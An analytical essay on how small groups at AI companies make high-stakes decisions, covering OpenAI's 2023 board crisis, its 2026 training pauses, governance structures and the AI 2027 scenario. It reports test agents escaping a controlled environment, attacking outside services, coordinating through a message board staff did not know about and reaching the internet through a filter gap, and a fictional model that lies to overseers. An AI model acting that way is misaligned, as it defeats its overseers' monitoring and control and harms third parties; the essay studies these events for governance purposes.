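Small groups at the leading AI companies have made several serious decisions in a hurry. The best documented is the OpenAI board's decision to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, because several of the people involved have since testified under oath. Outsiders know much less about how OpenAI decided to pause training in 2026. Nobody has released recordings of any of these meetings, and almost everyone who has described them had money, a reputation or a lawsuit at stake.

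### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its first duty was to the mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. The board had six members: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, without including him in the meeting.

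*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how the board reversed its decision within days. Brockman resigned the day of the decision. By Saturday, reporters were hearing that the board, under pressure from investors and staff, wanted both men back. On Sunday the board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, said it would hire Altman and Brockman. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. By Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep his seat.

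### What the directors missed

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described the preparations for Altman's removal. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. The outside directors then asked for evidence, and Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. The memo accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another.

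Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever also repeated her accounts of what other executives had said or experienced. He did not check them with those executives, and when a lawyer asked why, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested several people the board could talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

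Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, a serious mistake that he could have avoided. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk, so even those with no loyalty to Altman had a reason to sign the letter. Microsoft reportedly learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did.

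The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted without a full inquiry, without warning the people most affected and without hearing Altman's side, and had not expected to destabilise the company. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to worries about product safety. It found that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

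The table compares this evidence with Janis's seven defects in decision making.

| Defect | Evidence from November 2023 | Present? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few options discussed | Sutskever favoured dismissal, but little is public about the alternatives | Unclear |
| Aims not examined | Directors disagreed afterwards about whether the mission required the company to survive | Partly |
| Risks of the chosen option missed | They did not foresee the revolt by staff and investors | Yes |
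| Rejected options not revisited | Nothing public | Unclear |
| Experts not consulted | They took legal advice but did not sound out Microsoft or most executives | Partly |
| Favourable evidence preferred | The memo relied mainly on one executive, and Altman had no chance to reply | Yes |
| No plan for setbacks | They appointed two interim chief executives in three days | Yes |

The disagreement about aims came out at a meeting after Altman's dismissal. Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent, which he thought could be true in extreme circumstances but not in these. The directors had apparently not agreed before the dismissal on how much damage they would accept.

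OpenAI's directors were also improvising. According to Sutskever, on the Saturday they discussed a merger that would have put the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company, in charge of OpenAI. He was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were much more supportive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

A group can have these defects without groupthink, and there is little sign that the four directors were close. Sutskever had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley. Only weeks earlier, he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board over an article she had published that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. At one point he had supported her leaving. The full six-member board was in open conflict. There is also no public evidence that any of the four directors hid doubts about dismissing Altman. Their isolation and reliance on one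 main source fit Janis's theory, but inexperience and secrecy explain both at least as well.

### The directors' defence

Musk's case went to trial in April 2026. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" for the dismissal, but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). As examples, she had said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that the directors had told almost nobody except their lawyers about the dismissal in advance, because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. Sutskever gave much the same reason for not sending Altman the memo.

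This is a reasonable defence of the secrecy. Janis's advice to consult widely is hard to follow when the decision is whether to remove the leader, since anyone the directors consulted might have warned him. But the directors could have taken some precautions without telling anyone else. Each could have written down an estimate of how many employees might threaten to leave, and together they could have planned what to do if Microsoft sided with Altman.

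Later testimony supports the directors' complaint more than their procedure. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Murati's testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Yet she had signed the letter demanding his return. Sutskever said he had signed it to try to save the company. Both could have signed without changing their minds about Altman, so their signatures look more like compliance than a change of belief. But they had to fear the loss of the company, which is more serious than their colleagues' disapproval.

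All the witnesses' testimony needs careful reading. Musk owns a competing AI company, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that his lawyers used the former directors' and executives' testimony to attack Altman's credibility. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His criticism of the board's process helped OpenAI, although his memo helped Musk.

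### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services. The agents had cooperated for months by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about.

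OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Meanwhile it tested Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. After a few days of tests, the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, and it published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced the training pause on 18 August. According to OpenAI, some larger training runs stayed on hold until it restarted the main one on 28 August. The company released Astra about a week later.

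During the pause, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which added an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some of its training. It also adopted a rule that the monitoring system must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. This rule helps a hesitant group because nobody has to persuade the others to pause the run.

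The second pause began with a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to work offline found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in a Beijing business newspaper. OpenAI stopped that run permanently. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

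OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing a review of other incidents in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Lawmakers were also pressing AI companies to slow down. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the network gap, the other incidents and the political pressure each contributed to the decision.

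The pause ended on 1 October. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Neither pause looks like groupthink, since each time the company interrupted expensive work soon after it recognised a problem. The period before July is more troubling, because OpenAI had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and its agents had used their message board for months. Before the September incident, OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet. Overconfidence could explain both failures, but so could a shortage of staff or an honest technical mistake. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether anyone raised doubts and how colleagues responded.

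TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The policy also requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the critical level, so in August the leaders were at least partly following a rule they had adopted in calmer times. They were rewriting that policy when they announced the pause.

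### New procedures for dissent

Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines that resemble some of Janis's safeguards. Before a major training run starts or continues, the training team must explain in writing why it is safe. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team then writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

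The veto could make a large difference. Suppose a run has a serious flaw and each of the three reviewers has an independent 30 per cent chance of objecting. At least one will object 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7³), but a majority will object only 22 per cent of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller because the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company. The dissenting report may also have the weakness of any devil's advocate, although its author assesses the risk independently and may really disagree.

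### Who could say no

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman was one of its first members, along with Adam D'Angelo, Bret Taylor and Nicole Seligman, according to Fortune (2024). He left that September, when OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee major releases and could delay them. In 2025 its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release, so outsiders cannot judge how the committee uses its authority.

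OpenAI's preparedness team used to assess whether new models posed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded it at the end of July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack came to light. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

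According to TNW, specialists who sit beside the engineers may get a faster response to their warnings, but no single team now sees all the risks. The facts are divided among specialists, as in a hidden profile, so much depends on how well Jain brings their work together.

Several senior safety staff had also left, including Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Departures can make a group more uniform without anyone pressuring dissenters, though people leave companies for many reasons. Outside scrutiny has since increased. In November OpenAI began letting four research organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

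Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. But the trust does not make day-to-day decisions. Under Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, then informed the board and the trust.

At Google DeepMind, a council led by the co-founder Shane Legg advises on risks from very powerful AI, and a second council reviews projects for responsibility and safety. Both work inside a subsidiary, so Google's executives have the final say. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking more independence through a separate legal structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, and that Google had refused.

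### Calls to slow down together

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to similar trouble in August, and their statements differed more than their actions. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests, after someone mistakenly gave them internet access. A few days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said it would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But according to 北京商报, it moved about 150 engineers into safety and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

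In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should slow development of the most powerful models so that safety work could catch up. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits he proposed depended on industry-wide coordination. Altman also argued for a slower pace and suggested that the leading companies were discussing joint action.

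Some of the strongest warnings came from staff. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, though he thought the company was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

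People who publish such statements are not censoring themselves, and their readers can see that the companies' staff do not all agree. Competition explains the companies' behaviour better than groupthink does. Each company may believe that everyone should slow down and still expect to lose ground if it does so alone. OpenAI made this argument in a later proposal for shared limits, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. The argument is also convenient for companies that profit from continuing. OpenAI had already paused alone twice, which suggests that a leading company can stop for weeks without losing too much ground, though perhaps not for months.

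The American government opposed a slowdown for two reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the country could not pause because China would not. President Donald Trump said critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and promised to keep the lead. Trump evidently did not see a large lead as giving the country time to work on safety.

### Executives on their own power

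The founders of these companies worried early about who would control them. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the terms he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control" over human-level AI, according to emails made public through the lawsuit. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children when he died. At the trial, Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission.

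Amodei told CBS in 2025 that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks, and called for democratic standards to replace them. Sutskever was more pessimistic in his deposition. He expected that whoever ended up in charge of human-level AI would most likely be very good at gaining power, and compared the choice to choosing between politicians.

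Such statements are easy to make, and few have been tested. An exception is Altman's statement in June 2023 that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him five months later, and within five days the staff and investors had forced it to take him back.

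## Would a small group with a decisive AI lead decide well?

Nobody has yet held a decisive AI lead. OpenAI's directors in 2023 and its executives in 2026 had rivals close behind, so their decisions are an imperfect guide to what a group far ahead would do. People who have thought about that situation rely on general arguments, scenarios, games and historical comparisons. The closest comparison is probably the American decision to use the atomic bomb in 1945.

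### The case for yes

A long lead gives a group time. A company two years ahead can stop for six months and still be well in front. Its leaders could use the pause to wait for another round of tests or bring in critics, which would give them a chance to find out that they had agreed on a wrong choice. A company only one month ahead would fall behind if it stopped for six weeks.

A group far in front can also stop without anyone else's agreement. Suppose five companies are level, a pause works only if all five join, and each has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If their answers are independent, the chance that all five agree is 33 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a single leader with the same attitude. Real companies' answers would not be independent, because each is more willing to stop if the others do, but the companies' calls for a joint slowdown in 2026 suggest that agreeing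 on a pause is still difficult.

If each of five groups has an independent 10 per cent chance of mistakenly going ahead with a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single group.

The people deciding would also be close to the people who know most. When an engineer runs a test, the head of an AI company can question them about it the same afternoon, whereas Kennedy heard about the Bay of Pigs plan from its chief advocate. Small groups sometimes decide well under great strain, as the ExComm did in the first week of the Cuban missile crisis.

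Defenders of this view only need to show that the same people would decide better with a long lead than in a close race, which seems plausible. They don't need to claim that the group would be wise.

### The case for no

The leader would have good reason to work in secret, because rivals would want to steal its technology. But secrecy would also shut out many critics, and such insulation is one of the conditions that best fit the historical failures. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, AI companies already decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour by their models.

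The group would probably have a directive leader. Anyone who had taken a company to a decisive lead would have been right, or lucky, about several large bets that others doubted. Colleagues could reasonably defer to that person on the next bet, even if they had nothing to fear from disagreeing.

The members would also share beliefs and interests. People who think nobody should build very powerful AI rarely take jobs running a company that builds it, and those who come to think so may leave, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Those who stay often own shares, and a pause would cost all of them something.

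Such a group might also discover its mistakes too late to correct them. Kennedy knew within three days that the Bay of Pigs landing had failed, but a group that gave wide powers to an AI system with hidden aims might see only good results until it could no longer take those powers back.

These two cases conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about what a lead would allow a group to do and the second is about whether its members would do it.

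### One project or several?

Governments could try to create a large lead by merging the West's leading AI companies. Davidson and Hadshar examined this idea for the research organisation Forethought in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task at least as well as people can.

A merged project would combine the companies' computing power, which could lengthen America's lead over China and let it go more slowly later. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal American models, and a large project might become bureaucratic. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that if the government merged the companies to beat China, it might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead.

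A merger would also remove competitors, who have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's failings. A single project could adopt checks and balances as policy, but its leaders could abandon a policy more easily than they could get rid of a rival. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that merging is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they are very unsure.

*AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay, raises similar worries about a single project with a decisive advantage. It also grants that several projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

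The point about competitors may matter most for the quality of deliberation. A rival company is an outside critic whom the leader cannot fire or exclude from meetings. But its criticism is easy to discount because the rival stands to gain if the leader slows down.

Other proposals would bring more countries into the decision. In a Forethought podcast, Hadshar compares projects run by the United Nations, a single government, private companies or an international coalition, and discusses the philosopher William MacAskill's proposal for an "AGI Convention". In a coalition, some of the people in charge would owe their positions to other governments rather than to the project's leader. A coalition would probably take longer to decide and find it harder to keep secrets.

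### The committee in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of such a group is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In it, an American company called OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival. Its newest system, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of progress in AI research every week. The safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government and the company set up a joint Oversight Committee.

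The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive "feigns neutrality" and suggests a compromise, with OpenBrain adding safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, the fixes fail, and AI later kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, and people keep control.

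The committee hears the same arguments in both endings, so the outcome depends on two votes. Public pressure helps swing them, and the public knows about the danger only because of the leak. A company that kept its secrets better would have faced less pressure. OpenBrain had already sidelined or dismissed employees who sympathised with AI safety, for fear that they would talk.

The chief executive's behaviour also shows a weakness in Janis's advice that leaders should not state a preference early. A leader can follow that advice and still steer the group by writing the compromise that everyone then discusses.

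After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, which the scenario credits with "decreasing groupthink". By asking questions, they catch Agent-4 lying. But OpenBrain had only about ten experienced specialists with access to the project, so the newcomers brought knowledge as well as independence, and either could explain their success.

A larger lead does not make OpenBrain more cautious. In the ending where it continues, its lead grows to three months and China offers major concessions for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" Even in the better ending, the company later relies on safety arguments written mostly by AI systems, because its rival is close behind.

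Kokotajlo and colleagues chose how both votes would go, so neither is evidence of how a real committee would behave. They also warn that neither ending is a recommendation. Their later work relies less on one dominant group. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. *AI 2040: Plan A* is the team's account of what should happen instead. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown, and superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade spent making AI safe and spreading its power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan of this kind that would involve "multiple companies across multiple countries".

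### What players did in crisis exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising an American president on an imaginary AI crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, and the crisis changes halfway through. Girven, of RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in the first year or so, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs.

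*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already built it and asks the government for help. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

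This result weakens the argument that a lead gives a group more time. The players who thought a lead could be decisive were the ones in a hurry. But they were not securely ahead, so a group sure of its lead might behave differently.

In a companion report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs that begin with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players did not know who was responsible. They considered the attack an act of war if China was behind it, but wanted China's help at once if the cause was an AI system out of control. A confident early guess could therefore have committed them to almost the opposite of the response they needed. Some groups looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, which is a sensible approach for any hurried group that does not yet understand its problem. These steps included protecting critical infrastructure and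 isolating data centres that might be compromised.

In the game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies, usually for four or five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games. Teams playing companies generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached very powerful AI at about the same time. When the race split the players into national blocs, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

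If real rivals behaved like these players, a group with a decisive lead could pause on its own, but it would have to bargain with them, perhaps under threat of attack, before it could safely go ahead.

None of these exercises measured how well the groups deliberated, and no player risked a career or a fortune by disagreeing. RAND designed its exercises to find out what information and plans a government would need. The facilitator drew out the players' views, which a directive leader might not do. The findings on *Intelligence Rising* come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had also helped develop the game, whose rules assume a race.

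### The Interim Committee of 1945

In 1945 the United States was years ahead of every other country in atomic weapons, and a small committee advised President Truman on how to use them. Secretary of War Henry Stimson formed the Interim Committee in early May. According to the Nuclear Museum, it met eight times and had eight members:

- Stimson and his assistant, George Harrison;
- Ralph Bard, Under Secretary of the Navy;
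- William Clayton, an Assistant Secretary of State;
- James Byrnes, who represented Truman;
- Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, who ran much of America's wartime science.

Four physicists, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, advised Stimson's committee as its Scientific Panel. The committee set up the panel partly to calm scientists who were uneasy about using the bomb.

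On 31 May Lawrence suggested that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The group discussed this over lunch and rejected it, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The group feared that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might move American prisoners into the area or shoot down the plane, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a new weapon. These were real difficulties, but a discussion over lunch gave the group little time to consider the main alternative to bombing a city. The group decided that the United States should drop the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

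Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected. A committee under the physicist James Franck wrote a report urging the United States to show the weapon's power somewhere empty of people before using it on Japan. Otherwise, the report argued, nothing could prevent an arms race. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, the Scientific Panel disagreed, and the Interim Committee sided with the panel on 21 June.

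The committee did reconsider an option it had rejected, which Janis would have approved of. But it gave the job to a panel of four men who had taken part in the meeting where the option was rejected. Lawrence, who had suggested a demonstration, signed the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, in which the panel wrote that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The panel also disclaimed any special competence in political and military problems, although whether a demonstration would persuade Japan's government to surrender was largely a political question.

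Bard had gone along with the committee's recommendation, but on 27 June he wrote a memorandum for Stimson saying that Japan should have two or three days' warning. He wrote that he had felt this way ever since he joined the project. He also suggested that American envoys meet Japanese representatives and tell them about the bomb, Russia's position and any assurances Truman would give about the Emperor. The memorandum came six days after the committee's final decision and did not change the policy. A second-chance meeting might have brought out his doubts while the other members could still discuss them.

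After meeting the industrialists who had built the bomb plants, the committee's members believed that the United States was three to ten years ahead of the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb four years later. They still advised using the weapon as soon as possible, because the urgency came from the war with Japan, not from a competitor.

That is also where the comparison with AI is weakest. People were dying every day in 1945, so delay did obvious harm that a pause in AI training might not. The committee's members did not own the bomb or profit from it, and Truman made the final decision. They also knew roughly what the weapon would do, and it could not mislead them about its purpose. A group deciding whether to trust a powerful AI system would face a harder technical question and have more personal interest in the answer.

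### What a decisive lead would change

Of the conditions that harm group decisions, directive leadership has the strongest experimental evidence against it, and a decisive lead would probably make this problem worse. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could force the board to reinstate Sam Altman because Microsoft had offered to hire them. If a company had a decisive lead, its staff would have no comparable company to join, and it would need them less if AI did most of its research. *AI 2027* describes how an executive could replace subordinates with completely loyal AI systems. Employees could then no longer restrain a reckless leader or force the board to bring back one they supported.

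A lead gives a group time for careful procedures but removes some of the outside pressure to follow them. Rules that the group adopted before it took the lead would help, especially if someone outside the group could enforce them. Strict rules can make it hard for a faction to seize control, but they can also make it hard for the group to correct its own mistakes. In the better ending of *AI 2027*, the full committee must approve any change to the rules that govern the AI's behaviour. If approval must be unanimous, and each of 15 members independently approves a good change 90 per cent of the time, only 21 per cent of good changes pass.

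Such a group might share information well or badly. Its experts would be nearby, but secrecy tends to divide knowledge among people who are not allowed to discuss their work with each other, which creates a hidden profile. The group might also have more information than it could analyze without AI. Outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face had so much evidence that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, Axios reported. Executives deciding whether to trust an AI system might depend on similar systems for their facts.

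A decisive lead would also make the group members' judgements less independent of one another. Today several companies test their own models and sometimes reach different conclusions about the risks. If one group were far ahead, nobody outside it would have a comparable system to study unless the group gave them access to its own.

A lead could reduce haste more than it could improve the other conditions, provided the group knows how long its lead will last. The Interim Committee's estimate ran from three to ten years, and a group that expected three would plan very differently from one that expected ten. The lead also might not be decisive. The American think tank CNAS (2026) argues that a country that built AGI would not automatically dominate, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. A group that overestimated its lead could become overconfident and still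 lack the time to be careful.

### The chance that somebody speaks up

A group is more likely than any one member to notice a flaw in a plan, but this helps only if members voice their doubts. If each of eight members has an independent 0.3 chance of noticing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices is 0.94 (1 − 0.7⁸).

Suppose each of a group's eight members has a 0.3 chance of noticing a flaw. If those who notice it speak up 90 per cent of the time, each member has a 0.27 chance of noticing and reporting it, and the group hears about it with probability 0.92 (1 − 0.73⁸). If they speak up only 20 per cent of the time, each member's chance falls to 0.06, and the probability that the group hears about the flaw falls to 0.39 (1 − 0.94⁸). Two members of the outspoken group would have a 0.47 chance of raising the flaw, more than all eight members of the quiet group. The quiet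 group would need 41 members to match the outspoken eight.

In these calculations, members notice flaws independently, but people with the same training and interests probably would not. Suppose that half of all fatal flaws lie in a blind spot that every member shares, and that each member has a 0.6 chance of noticing any other flaw. Each member still notices 30 per cent of flaws overall, but the probability that the group hears about a flaw is now 0.50 for the outspoken group and 0.32 for the quiet one. Adding a ninth insider to the outspoken group makes almost no difference. Adding an equally outspoken outsider who does not share the blind spot, and who notices any flaw with probability 0.3, raises that group's probability to 0.63.

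Members may also stay silent for a shared reason. If members notice flaws independently, as in the first case, but the leader's attitude silences everybody 80 per cent of the time and nobody the rest of the time, each member who notices a flaw still speaks up 20 per cent of the time on average. However, the group hears about the flaw with probability 0.19 instead of 0.39.

A group that hears an objection still has to work out whether it is right, because people also object to sound plans. If each member wrongly sees a fatal flaw in a sound plan 10 per cent of the time and mentions it 90 per cent of the time, the outspoken group hears an objection to 53 per cent of its sound plans. A long lead would be most useful for investigating objections, which usually takes longer than raising them. But the group also has to be willing to act on what it finds. OpenBrain's committee heard the full case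 against Agent-4, and in one ending six of its ten members still voted to continue.

### Good deliberation and good aims

A group can deliberate well in pursuit of a bad aim. Its members could search widely for options, welcome criticism and plan for setbacks while working out how to keep power for themselves, and doing so would make them more likely to succeed. In Janis's model, good decision-making includes examining the group's objectives, but a group can examine a selfish objective and keep it.

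In the better ending of *AI 2027*, some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world. Their committee lets all its members read one another's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot against a colleague. This would not protect the public if the members all agreed to seize power. They also discuss whether the AI should serve everyone's interests equally, and whether "everyone" means all people or only Americans, but mostly avoid answering.

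The safeguards against bad aims therefore differ from those against bad reasoning. Outside experts can tell a group that its plan will not work, but someone outside the group must have the authority to stop a plan that would work but harm others. Voters, courts and legislatures normally have that authority, but a group that controlled a decisive technology might be able to ignore them. In *AI 2027*, Congress gains real influence only if the committee is divided, because a united committee could turn all its AI systems against Congress.
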